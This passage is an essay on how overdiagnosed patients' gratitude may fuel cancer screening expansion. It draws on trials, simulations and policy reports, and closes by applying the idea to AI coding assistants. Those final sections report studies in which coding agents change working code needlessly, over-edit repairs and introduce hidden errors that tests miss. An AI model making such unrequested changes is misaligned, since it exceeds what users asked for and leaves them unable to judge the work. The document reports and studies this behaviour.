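Stories can also increase testing without any change in policy. Men in Britain, mainly those over 50, can already ask their doctor for a PSA test. The UK NSC's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) suggests that more PSA testing and an ageing population may be among the reasons prostate cancer diagnoses have risen over the past ten years. A man who asks for the test after reading about Cameron is part of the loop even if the country has no screening programme.

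### The Dutch council's account

The idea of the popularity paradox has reached policymakers in the Netherlands. In April 2025 the Council for Health and Society (RVS), which advises the Dutch government, published *Iedereen bijna ziek* ("Everyone Almost Ill"), a report on the unwanted effects of increasing diagnosis. It includes a circular diagram of the paradox, in which more screening causes more overdiagnosis, which produces more positive stories, which make screening look more valuable, which leads to more screening. Vos and Westgeest left the stories out of their short summary, but the council treated them as central, as Raffle and Gray had done.

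Besides grateful patients, the council also blamed specialists. It argued that they tend to favour screening in their own field because they spend their days with people whose disease is advanced and naturally wish they had seen these patients sooner. General practitioners see many healthy people and are more often critical. The British consultation fits this pattern, since the urological surgeons' association opposed the cautious draft and the general practitioners' college supported it. The council added that health charities each fight for attention to their own disease. It also cited research in which 90% of scientific articles on cancer screening reported benefits and only 10% reported the most important harms.

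The Dutch cabinet replied a year later in *Kwaliteit van zorg* (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, 2026), a letter to parliament. The health minister agreed that screening is almost self-evidently popular, so expanding it seems to be the norm rather than a choice that needs careful thought. The minister described the pressure to expand as a permanent part of policymaking. But the cabinet still considered the benefits of the existing national programmes greater than their harms, and pointed out that an independent health council weighs both before any new programme begins.

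A government's own statement that it faces this pressure is better evidence than a diagram. But in the letter, the minister attributes the pressure to several causes, including the intuitive appeal of finding disease early and the experience of professionals who treat serious illness, and does not single out people who were overdiagnosed.

### How much of the pressure comes from gratitude

The most obvious alternatives to gratitude are money and fear of lawsuits. Vos and Westgeest argue that paying doctors for each service encourages overuse, and that the threat of lawsuits leads them to do more than patients need. The Dutch council lists fear of complaints and financial incentives among the reasons doctors order tests, though it was discussing tests for patients with symptoms. In the United States, Welch cites an estimate that cancer screening costs $43 billion a year and thinks the true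 figure is closer to $100 billion. He adds that American doctors are often graded on how much preventive care they provide. A doctor there could recommend a mammogram to earn more, improve her rating or protect herself from lawsuits, even if she had never met a grateful patient.

These motives are weaker in Britain. The NHS pays most hospital doctors a salary, and a general practitioner earns little or nothing extra by ordering a PSA test, yet the campaign for prostate screening is strong. Such a campaign therefore doesn't require that doctors be paid for each service. Companies with commercial interests took part in the consultation, but they disagreed. Bayer opposed the draft, while Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, and Antegenes, a genetic testing company, supported it.

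If overdiagnosed patients were the main source of enthusiasm, the pressure to expand screening should be greatest for the tests that overdiagnose most. The British campaign for PSA testing fits that prediction. The Dutch letter fits it less well, because the minister described the same pressure around pregnancy and birth, where cancer survivors play no part. People seem to like early detection in general, and many believe in it before they have a test. As noted earlier, nine in ten men who declined prostate screening were already fairly sure that early treatment extends life. They may have got that belief from survivors, but it could equally have come from doctors, health campaigns or common sense.

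In a commentary on Welch and Frankel's calculation, Timothy Wilt and Melissa Partin considered it legitimate to worry about a self-perpetuating cycle of survivors and screening. They also noted that numerous studies had found a doctor's recommendation to be the strongest predictor of whether a woman has mammograms. This finding does not rule out the paradox, because doctors hear their patients' gratitude and could be influenced by it. But it suggests that a survivor's newspaper interview matters less than what a woman's own doctor tells her.

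The British case supports a limited version of the loop. Many people believed in the test, spoke up for it, and reached both the committee and ministers. But the committee did not count how many respondents credited a test with saving them, and some other respondents were relatives of men diagnosed late. Nobody can therefore say what share of the pressure came from gratitude, let alone from overdiagnosed men. To estimate that share, researchers would need to compare places with similar rules and payment systems but different numbers of people who believe screening saved them.

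### The survivors who are right

Advocates of screening can fairly reply that some of the witnesses really were saved. At the European trial's rate of one death prevented for every 456 men invited, which the UK NSC accepts, a programme that invited a million men would prevent about 2,200 deaths. The men it saved would be telling the truth if they said so in public, and it would be absurd to dismiss them because other men tell the same story by mistake.

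A committee needs trials to learn how many deaths a screening test prevents, because hearing more patient testimony cannot provide that number. Testimony can add information that mortality figures leave out, such as how patients experience advanced disease and which side effects they find hardest to live with.

A reader of the Healthy Debate article raised another benefit that does not show up in death rates. She wrote that early detection can spare a woman the loss of a breast, even if she would have survived either way, and compared this to losing a couple of fingers instead of an arm. The article supports part of her argument by reporting that women whose cancers are found through screening have, on average, less aggressive treatment than other patients. But screening also finds more cancers, so more women are treated. A woman with a harmless tumour would usually have the smaller operation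 too, and would be just as thankful to have kept her breast, though without the mammogram she would have had no operation.

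## How correction arrives, and what changes when people are told

The UK committee could maintain its position despite 834 objections because it had trial results to support it. Trials provide the correction that patients' own experience does not, but they take years, and doctors may treat many people needlessly in the meantime. In *Saving lives or harming the healthy?*, Karanfil and Sterman (2020) used a computer simulation to study how such delays affect screening guidelines. Modelling PSA testing in the United States from 1980 onwards, they found that guidelines can swing too far in both directions even if the underlying facts never change.

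### A guideline that follows old evidence

The main quantity in the simulation is the threshold V, the PSA level above which a result counts as positive. It starts at 4 nanograms per millilitre. The simulated policymakers don't know the best threshold, so they look at the reported ratio of harm to benefit. If the ratio is below 1, they lower the threshold and more men test positive. If it is above 1, they raise the threshold. Two equations describe this:

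V* = [1 + β × (reported harm-to-benefit ratio − 1)] × α × V

dV/dt = (V* − V) ÷ τ

V* is policymakers' target for the threshold, and dV/dt is the speed at which the threshold moves towards it. β is the strength of their reaction to the evidence (0.5 in the main run), and τ is the time they take to adjust (1.5 years). α is outside pressure, for example from patient groups. A value of 1 means no pressure, and a value below 1 lowers the threshold.

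If the reported ratio is 0.8 and there is no outside pressure, the target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the threshold starts to fall at about 0.27 a year (0.4 ÷ 1.5). The target falls too, because it is always a percentage of the current threshold. If the reported ratio stayed at 0.8, the threshold would halve in just over ten years.

The reported ratio lags behind the true one by an average of 12 years, because researchers need time to collect, assess and publish results. If harms overtake benefits in year 10, policymakers are still looking mostly at results from the early years, when benefits exceeded harms, so they keep lowering the threshold. By the time the reports turn unfavourable, the threshold is far too low. Policymakers then raise it, and because of the same lag, they keep raising it after the true ratio has recovered.

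The recommended starting age, initially 50, follows a similar equation, except that the public takes about two years to respond to a change. Lowering the age brings in younger men, who are less likely to have cancer. By Karanfil and Sterman's figures, lowering it from 50 to 40 would reduce the share of screened men who have cancer from 47% to 40%, so a larger share of positive results would be false alarms.

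In the main run, the threshold and the starting age both drop sharply in the first decade, overshoot, and then swing around a lower level. The overshoot is larger when evidence takes longer to arrive, and when policymakers react more strongly to it, since the evidence is out of date. More surprisingly, the overshoot is also larger when the public responds faster, presumably because people then follow a mistaken recommendation sooner. Karanfil and Sterman varied the evidence delay from 5 to 20 years and the public's delay from 1 to 5 years. The swings persisted in most runs, and in 5% of them screening ended up inappropriate.

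They consider this a rough match for American history, in which screening criteria widened for decades and then narrowed. The usual formal PSA threshold for a biopsy was 4, but researchers have assumed that doctors in the 1990s used about 2.5 in practice. In 2008 the US Task Force found too little evidence to recommend PSA tests for men under 75, and in 2012 it advised against them altogether. But the evidence was also changing in those years, as the large trials began to report. The history is therefore compatible with the simulation but doesn't show that delay caused the swings.

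### What the simulation counts as harm

Karanfil and Sterman calculate the ratio from a points system. Each cancer the test finds earns 2 points of benefit, and each healthy man it correctly clears earns 1. Each false positive adds 1.75 points of harm, and each missed cancer adds 2. They name overdiagnosis as a possible harm of screening but give it no points, and they leave a separate category for harmless cancers to future work. Overdiagnosing a man therefore counts as 2 points of benefit, and missing a harmless cancer counts as 2 points of harm.

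In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 men have cancer. With a high threshold, the test finds 200 of the cancers and gives 100 false positives, while a low threshold raises those numbers to 270 and 420. Half of the cancers are harmless, and the test finds harmless and dangerous ones equally often. The last column of the table counts a harmless cancer as a false positive if the test finds it and as a correct all-clear if the test misses it.

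| Threshold | Harm-to-benefit ratio, all cancers counted as dangerous | Ratio with harmless cancers counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| High | 375 ÷ 1,000 = 0.38 | 450 ÷ 850 = 0.53 |
| Low | 795 ÷ 820 = 0.97 | 1,001 ÷ 565 = 1.77 |

Under the original scoring, the low threshold just passes, and policymakers would lower it further. If they counted harmless cancers separately, they would see that the harm was nearly twice the benefit and would raise the threshold. The revised scoring still understates the harm, because an unnecessary operation is usually much worse than a false alarm.

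Evidence can fail to correct a guideline because it is wrong as well as because it is late. If the people who add up the benefits make the same mistake as the grateful patient, waiting 12 years for their report will not help. They can avoid that mistake by counting deaths in randomised trials and estimating overdiagnosis separately.

The target of 1 is also questionable. At a ratio of 1, harm equals benefit, so screening does no net good. In the original scoring, policymakers aiming for that ratio would move from the high threshold to the low one, which would cut the net benefit from 625 points to 25. Karanfil and Sterman accept that the best target could differ from 1 in practice.

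### If grateful patients push on the guideline

The simulation builds on an idea of the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who argued that any imperfect test wrongs both people who have the condition but are missed and people who don't have it but are treated as if they did. Each group presses policymakers to move the threshold in its favor, and he thought the resulting cycles lasted about 30 years.

In screening, the second group exerts hardly any pressure, because nearly all people who have had a false positive are glad they were tested, and overdiagnosed people may even campaign for more testing. Karanfil discusses cancer survivors in connection with this asymmetry in a doctoral thesis, *Why Clinical Practice Guidelines Shift Over Time* (2016). There are many possible campaigners, since PSA testing has nearly doubled an American man's lifetime risk of a prostate cancer diagnosis, according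 to the conference abstract *Risk Perception, Preferences and Behaviors in Cancer Screening*.

The published simulations do not include this pressure, because Karanfil and Sterman keep α at 1 throughout. The following extension is not theirs, and its numbers are invented. Suppose α falls as people who credit the test accumulate:

α = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × G)

where G is the number of grateful patients in tens of thousands. Suppose too that there are 2,000 more of them every year, and that the reported ratio stays at 1.1, which means policymakers should be raising the threshold.

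| Year | Grateful patients | α | Threshold with their pressure | Threshold without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.91 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 30,000 | 0.87 | 3.2 | 6.6 |

The evidence outweighs gratitude for the first five years, so the threshold rises. The two cancel out in year 5, and after that gratitude is stronger. By year 10 the threshold is back where it started and still falling, although every report in that time has shown more harm than benefit.

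In the full simulation the reported ratio would not stay at 1.1. A falling threshold would increase the true harm, and the reports would eventually reflect it. Setting V* equal to V gives the reported ratio at which the threshold stops moving:

reported ratio = 1 + (1/α − 1) ÷ β

With no grateful patients, the evidence can stop the expansion once harm equals benefit. With 20,000, harm must exceed benefit by 20%, and with 40,000, by 40%. If the number of grateful patients levels off, because as many die each year as join, the evidence can still stop the expansion once harm reaches the threshold for that number. If the number keeps growing, the amount of harm needed to stop the expansion grows too.

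The result depends on how much each grateful patient influences the guideline, which nobody has measured. The effect may be close to zero for the UK committee. It was probably larger when the US Congress overruled the advice on mammograms, but patients were only one source of pressure.

### Telling people before the test

Guidelines change slowly. Rather than wait, doctors could tell people about overdiagnosis before those people decide whether to have a test. This information comes from what happened to others, so it isn't strictly feedback, but it could serve the same purpose.

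Few people are told about overdiagnosis. *Walking the tightrope* (McCaffery, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) cites an Australian survey in which 18% of men screened for prostate cancer and 10% of women screened for breast cancer said they had been told about it. In an American survey, the figure was 9.5%.

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options and their likely results. *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* (Hersch, Barratt and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of one in New South Wales. It uses "overdetection" to mean overdiagnosis by screening. The researchers randomly assigned 879 women aged 48 to 50 to one of two versions. Both covered deaths prevented and false positives, but only one explained overdiagnosis and how often it happens. About three weeks later, interviewers who did not know which version each woman had received asked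 about her knowledge, attitudes and plans. *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* reports what the women did over two years.

| Result | With overdiagnosis explained | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 29% | 17% |
| Positive attitude to screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to be screened | 74% | 87% |
| Made an informed choice | 24% | 15% |
| Had been screened after two years | 55.1% | 56.0% |

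The researchers counted a choice as informed if the woman had adequate knowledge and her intention matched her attitude. Most women failed the knowledge test, partly because it included numbers. When the researchers scored knowledge only on the concepts, 50% of the women who had read about overdiagnosis made an informed choice, compared with 19% of the others.

The two versions differed only in the information about overdiagnosis, so the trial is good evidence that this information made women less enthusiastic. But the groups differed by only about one point in attendance, compared with 13 points in intentions, even though the gain in understanding lasted. In both groups, far fewer women attended than had planned to. The trial can't exclude a moderate effect on attendance, because the confidence interval runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about six.

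Other trials have had mixed results on attendance. An Italian trial of women receiving their first invitation, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, compared an interactive aid with a standard online brochure. Awareness of overdiagnosis was 38% with the aid and 25% with the brochure, but attendance was almost the same, at 84% and 83%. Fewer than half of the 2,119 women completed the study, and those who did may have been unusually committed to screening. In France, Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues (2016) found lower attendance when women aged 50 to 74 received a decision aid leaflet (*Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate*).

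The evidence of an effect is a little stronger for PSA testing. McCaffery and colleagues cite a review in which decision aids reduced the number of men choosing the test by 13% across nine studies. One possible reason is that a woman in a national programme receives an invitation to a mammogram, whereas a man often has to decide with his doctor whether to have a PSA test at all.

Information can also change what happens after a diagnosis. McCaffery and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 394 women how they would want to treat DCIS of the breast. The share who preferred surgery to medication or monitoring was 47% when the researchers called it "non-invasive cancer", 34% when they called it a "breast lesion" and 31% when they called it "abnormal cells". These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a new name could reduce overtreatment even if just as many women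 had mammograms.

### A day of discussion in Denmark

Besides deciding about their own tests, people can advise on whether a screening programme should exist. In September 2020, Danish researchers held a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of people learn about an issue, discuss it and answer the same questions before and after. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) describes how 89 men and women watched a 20-minute video about mammography and spent about five hours in online discussion. They could question a health economist, an anthropologist from the Danish Cancer Society and a doctor from the Nordic Cochrane collaboration, which reviews medical evidence.

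Participants learned a lot, mainly from the video. At the start, 1% could answer at least two-thirds of the factual questions correctly, and after the video 56% could. The share who knew that screening leads some women to have unnecessary treatment rose from about 15% to about 90% by the end of the day.

Participants' support for the Danish screening programme fell. Jensen, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Mammography screening*, report that 72% strongly agreed at the start that it should continue. This dropped to 55% after the video, rose to 65% after participants talked to each other and to the experts, and was 58% a month later. So some of the video's effect wore off, and most of the group still strongly supported screening.

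Jensen and colleagues found practically no relationship between the change in people's knowledge and the change in their support (a correlation of 0.03). They had expected the people who learned most to lose the most enthusiasm. People's views of the programme did change along with their judgement of whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

The participants also changed their minds about how much benefit was enough. Before the video, 25% said it would be enough for screening to prevent one death among 1,000 women over 20 years. By the end of the day, 42% said so. They may have decided on reflection that saving one life justifies the programme, or they may have accepted less benefit, after learning how small it was, to keep a programme they already liked. Even at the end, 60% made a recommendation that did not fit the levels of benefit and overdiagnosis they had called acceptable.

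The poll had only 89 participants and no control group, so it can't give a precise estimate of what an informed public would think. Opinion probably also depends on the figures people receive. The researchers counted an answer of 8 to 14 overdiagnosed women per 1,000 as correct, which is close to the UK panel's estimate but several times the newer English one. Support might have fallen less if participants had been given the lower figure.

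Community juries have sometimes been more sceptical. McCaffery and colleagues describe an Australian jury of 12 men who advised the government not to invest in PSA testing and to give doctors and patients better information instead. Afterwards, the jurors were less inclined to have the test than 15 men in a control group. A New Zealand jury on mammography changed its recommendation at least partly because of overdiagnosis.

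### People who want screening even without a benefit

The strongest evidence that informing people has limited effect comes from a British experiment reported in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,018 adults made nine choices, each between two imaginary screening programmes for an unnamed cancer and no screening. The programmes differed in how many deaths and cancers they prevented per 1,000 people, and in how many overdiagnoses, false positives and missed cancers they caused.

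The researchers explained almost all of the popularity paradox to participants, telling them that overdiagnosed people would have treatment they did not need, would not know this, and "would think that screening had saved their life". Even so, overdiagnosis accounted for only 4% to 7% of the weight in people's choices across the ranges they tested, compared with 41% to 44% for deaths prevented and 20% to 25% each for false positives and missed cancers.

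Dividing the statistical weight of one death by that of one overdiagnosed case suggests that participants treated one prevented death as worth roughly 25 overdiagnosed cases in one sample and 45 in the other. The UK panel estimated that screening overdiagnoses about three women for each death it prevents. Accepting that rate is reasonable, since most people would consider death far worse than an unnecessary operation.

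About two-thirds of participants seemed hardly to weigh benefits against harms. The researchers' model predicts that these people would choose screening at least 76% of the time even if it prevented no deaths or cancers. Only about a quarter of participants made choices that clearly reflected both benefits and harms.

Some participants may not have understood the information. Most found the task difficult, and the researchers had removed three comprehension questions because they intimidated people and caused them to drop out. The experiment also predicted that between 9% and 50% of people would accept a programme like British breast screening, whereas about 70% of invited women attend. Real decisions also depend on things the experiment left out, such as reassurance and trust in the health service.

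The members of the public who helped design the survey recommended leaving out any mention of harms, but the researchers overruled them. *Improving communication about cancer screening* (Hersch, Nickel and colleagues, 2017) also concludes that most people would still prefer to be screened after learning about risks such as overdiagnosis.

### What guidelines can do

If most people want screening whatever they read, guidelines may have more effect than leaflets, because they influence whether a doctor offers the test. American PSA testing fell after the Task Force advised against it in 2012, and later recovered. The fall suggests that a recommendation can weaken the loop even if patients don't understand overdiagnosis or change their minds about screening, because their doctors stop ordering the test.

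The recovery in testing is harder to interpret. It could reflect pressure from patients and urologists, but the Task Force also softened its advice in 2018, and doctors who offered the test more often after that were following the guideline. The Task Force's reasons included longer follow-up of the trials and wider use of monitoring, which reduces overtreatment. A rise in testing for these reasons could be a sensible response to better evidence.

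Guidelines also compete with habit and with each other. Karanfil and Sterman compare the starting ages recommended by four American organisations since the early years of PSA testing, and only the American Cancer Society's stayed the same. They also cite a finding that American men were more likely to have PSA testing than bowel cancer screening, although there was much better evidence that bowel screening prevents deaths. In the 2004 American telephone survey, cited in Hersch and colleagues' review, 77% of men said they would keep having prostate tests even if their doctor advised against it.

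A sudden reversal may also reduce trust in policymakers. A science reporter told Karanfil and Sterman that the public had learned to see early detection as vital, and was angry to hear ten years later that doctors had oversold it. Reviewing the evidence more often and changing the advice in smaller steps might prevent some of this anger and distrust.

The remedies act at different points in the loop:

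| Remedy | Link it weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aids | Enthusiasm leads people to have the test | Gratitude after treatment |
| Milder names for low-risk disease | A diagnosis leads to treatment | The number of diagnoses |
| Deliberative polls and juries | Popularity persuades policymakers | The views of everyone who did not take part |
| Guidelines against a test | Doctors offer it routinely | Demand from patients |
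| Faster reports that count overdiagnosis | Misleading figures support expansion | Personal stories |

None of them makes overdiagnosis visible in an individual patient. The trials of decision aids measured knowledge, plans and attendance, so they cannot show whether a woman who had read about overdiagnosis would be slower to credit the test if it later found a cancer. The British experiment gives little reason to expect that she would be.

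### Whether information deters people who would benefit

The main objection to telling people about overdiagnosis is that some will avoid a test that would have saved them. Suppose 10,000 women receive the information and 13% of them never attend, matching the gap in intentions in the Australian trial. The UK panel estimated that screening prevents one death for every 180 women who attend over 20 years, so about seven of the women who stayed away would die when screening would have saved them. About 22 others would avoid overdiagnosis on the panel's figures, but only about three would on the lower English estimate.

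With that lower estimate, the objection is serious, because informing women would lead to about two deaths for each case of overdiagnosis it avoided. But attendance in the trial fell by only about one percentage point. If that is the true effect, there would be about one extra death for every 20,000 women informed. The trial was too small to show whether the information reduced attendance at all.

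Declining screening can be a reasonable choice for a woman who understands the figures, even if she later dies of breast cancer. She may care more about avoiding unnecessary treatment than about a small reduction in her risk of death. The objection is stronger for women who misunderstand the figures. Only 29% of those who read about overdiagnosis reached the trial's standard of adequate knowledge, so some of those who turned against screening may have done so because they overestimated the harm.

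Leaving the information out doesn't solve this problem, since the women who did not receive it knew even less and were keener on screening. McCaffery and colleagues add that patients may lose trust if they discover that doctors withheld information about the harms. Since 2013 the English programmes have tried to avoid pressuring people or overloading them with information. The leaflet sent with the invitation sets out benefits and harms, explains that declining can be reasonable, and points to further detail for those who want it.

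Telling people about overdiagnosis after they have been treated is harder to justify. McCaffery and colleagues warn that publicity about it could distress these patients. The 63-year-old man might learn that his operation may have been unnecessary, but he could not undo it.

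## Whether users can tell that an AI system's fix was unnecessary

An unnecessary fix is a change that an AI system makes to something that would have caused no trouble if left alone. AI assistants now check and edit a great deal of code. If people thank them for unnecessary fixes, something like the popularity paradox could develop, unless users can tell which fixes were unnecessary. Unlike the man of 63, a programmer who accepts an unnecessary fix can usually restore the old code in seconds.

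### A function that already worked

Suppose a woman who runs a small online shop uses a program to work out what each parcel costs to send. One function, a short self-contained piece of the program, divides the day's courier bill by the number of parcels, and it has worked for three years. She asks an AI assistant to check it. The assistant says the function will crash if a bill arrives on a day with no parcels, because a computer cannot divide by zero. It replaces three lines of code with 25 and says the problem is solved. She runs the program, sees the usual figures and thanks the assistant.

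The weakness was real, but the program may use this function only when a courier bill arrives, and a bill may arrive only if she has sent something. Whether she needed the fix depends on what happens later.

| Kind of fix | What happens in the shop | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | The courier starts charging a monthly fee, so a bill arrives on a day with no parcels | The program works |
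| Unnecessary, with a cost she notices | No such bill ever arrives, and the new code stops her invoices from printing | An error the same afternoon |
| Unnecessary, with a cost that is unseen or comes later | No such bill ever arrives, and the new code rounds each cost to the nearest penny, which could put her records out by up to £25 over 5,000 parcels | The program works |

A fix resembles overdiagnosis only when its harm is hidden or delayed. In that case, the assistant has found a real weakness that would never have mattered, the user is pleased with the result, and she is unlikely to blame the fix if her accounts are a few pounds out at the end of the year. If her invoices stop printing, she will restore the old code and probably complain. Prostate screening lacks this kind of negative feedback.

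A reported bug that does not exist is more like a false positive. Suppose the old function already handled days with no parcels, but the assistant missed the line that handled them. Running the old function with zero parcels would reveal the mistake, as a biopsy would reveal a false positive. But if the assistant reports the bug and rewrites the code in one step, it skips that test, and the shop owner may never find out.

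### How often AI systems change working code

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested coding agents, which are AI systems that read files, run commands and edit code on their own. They gave the agents 200 real bug reports from open-source projects, but had already applied the official fix for each bug. The agents should have left the program alone, though they could add tests or comments without penalty. They could check the project's history, which showed that the latest change had fixed the bug. The five models still made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

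Out-of-date reports are common. The paper cites an earlier study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The researchers tried four versions on two of the models.

| Instruction | Needless changes, Sonnet 4.6 | Needless changes, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
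| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agents to look for the bug first did not help unless the instruction also made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. With each of the last two instructions, Sonnet 4.6 recognised in about 80% of runs that somebody had already fixed the bug. With the third, it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs, so in at least one run in seven it changed the code despite recognising that the bug was gone.

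Some of these changes may have been useful. In most of the runs with needless changes, Sonnet 4.6 altered code unrelated to the reported bug, which the benchmark counts as a failure even if the change fixed another real weakness. But 47% of these runs included a change that had no meaningful effect on what the program did.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested whether agents fail to change code that needs fixing. They took 150 cases in which an earlier repair had failed, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 changed the code in 29% of these cases, less often than when nothing was wrong. GPT-5.4 mini changed broken code in 23% of cases and working code in 39.5%. The comparison is rough, because the broken cases involved harder bugs. Still, if one of these agents changed the code, a user could infer very little about whether it had needed changing.

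The instruction that best prevented unnecessary changes to working code also made the two models less likely to change broken code, which they did in only 19% and 6% of cases. Raising the PSA threshold involves a similar trade-off, because it reduces false alarms but misses more cancers.

Even when there is a bug to fix, the repair can be much bigger than necessary. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short functions that worked and introduced one or two small errors into each. They therefore knew the smallest repair, which simply reversed the errors. They measured how much further a model went:

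excess editing = share of the code the model changed − share the smallest repair changes

The researchers counted the code in tokens, meaning single words, numbers and symbols. If a model changes 20 tokens in a 100-token function when changing one would fix the bug, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Among repairs that passed the tests, the excess averaged 0.195 across the leading models.

In one case, changing a single line was enough to repair a function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Both versions passed the same five tests. Other models repaired the function by adding as few as two lines, so a good repair did not need the extra code. When the request included an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131 and slightly more repairs passed.

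A large repair isn't always unnecessary, since a bug may have several good fixes. A reviewer therefore examined 100 of the largest repairs without knowing which model had written them, and found unnecessary edits in 82% of the cases that could be decided. The functions averaged only about ten lines, and the errors were artificial. But *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found unnecessary edits in full-sized projects too. Across 6,724 patches (sets of changes) that solved their task, 2,717 of the 15,191 units of code, or 18%, were unnecessary.

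*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) provides older evidence of false alarms. The researchers showed three models correct solutions to programming problems and asked whether each met its requirements. On one set of problems, GPT-4o recognised 52% of the solutions as correct when it had to answer only yes or no, but only 11% when the researchers also asked for an explanation and a fix for anything wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 78% to 67%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 59% to 53%.

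The collapse occurred only in GPT-4o, and all three models are now old. The researchers used only correct code, so the results don't show how well the models could tell good code from bad. But they suggest that the shop owner's wording matters, and that asking a model to "find and fix any problems" could produce more false alarms than asking "does this work?"

### Costs that the tests miss

Programmers usually judge a fix by running tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right answer in particular cases. If the tests pass, a user has good reason to think the fix worked. But the tests can still pass when the fix has broken a case that nobody wrote a test for.

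*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a repair to a program that decodes messages from a device and records its position. The correct repair added one check that enough data remained before the program read the next item. An AI model added six checks, of which three were pointless and another introduced an error. If a message broke off at a certain place, the program would skip the step that reads the time, read part of the time as the device's status and record a wrong position. All the tests passed because none covered such a message.

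This is close to the worst version of the shop owner's fix. The user's bug is repaired and the tests pass, but the fix has introduced an error that will give a wrong position when an unusual message arrives. Somebody will then have to trace the error back to a fix that everyone thought had succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues give some idea of how often such harm is possible. They classified 530 repairs with especially large unnecessary changes, from five leading models, and found that 35% changed the function's outputs or its effects on other parts of the program. The most common unnecessary change, found in 64%, was to add checks and fallbacks. These may do no harm beyond giving the next person who works on the code more to read.

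### Whether users notice

Developers can recognise an oversized repair if they see a smaller one beside it. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing where they came from. In 95% of the pairs on which they reached a decision, they found the repair with less excess editing easier to review. But the shop owner sees only one repair, so she has to imagine a smaller one to notice that hers is too big.

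People seem to find it difficult to compare how a task went with AI to how it would have gone without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

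The developers had noticed many individual faults. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They could judge a suggestion by reading it, but to judge the time saved, they had to imagine doing the same task without AI. Like treated patients, they never saw the alternative, because nobody did any task both ways. Their estimate of the time saved after the trial was close to what they had expected before it.

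The trial is now mainly of historical interest. It used tools from early 2025, and it measured time, not unnecessary fixes. In a follow-up study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

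METR calls these results very weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. METR thinks AI probably was speeding developers up by early 2026. If so, developers may now be right that it helps, although they could still be wrong about how much.

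METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One possible reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate chart that nobody needs. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the earlier trial, but AI may also help less with their work.

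METR examined the seven survey respondents who claimed the largest gains, at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the public work of only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents were volunteers, many from METR's own networks. Nobody measured their actual productivity, so the survey is better evidence of what people believe about AI's help than of whether they are right.

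### What people reject

Users reject much of what AI systems write. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined 53,600 edits and found that developers tend to either keep a suggestion with few changes or delete it completely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that project maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests (proposed code changes) written with AI agents and 91.0% of those written by people.

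Most rejections had little to do with faulty code. Sometimes another developer had already made the change, and sometimes the request was too large. Both reasons suggest that reviewers catch some unnecessary edits. But reviewers can reject only what they notice, so the 83.8% may include many changes that nobody needed. Neither paper's figures show how often people accepted an edit and later removed it as unnecessary.

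People may also resent help they did not ask for. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 761 working adults imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions they asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and in others the help was unrequested. Unrequested help made people feel their competence or independence was under threat, and those who felt this were less willing to accept the help or use the AI in future. A second experiment with 571 people found the same reaction, whether the AI offered to help or went ahead without asking.

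This is evidence that users won't always be grateful. The shop owner asked for a check, not 25 new lines, and might take the rewrite as criticism of her code. A user who feels criticised might also examine the change more carefully. But the participants were reacting to an imagined offer, not to a problem that the AI appeared to have solved. Someone who dislikes the interruption could still be thankful later if she believes it prevented a crash.

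### Running the old version again

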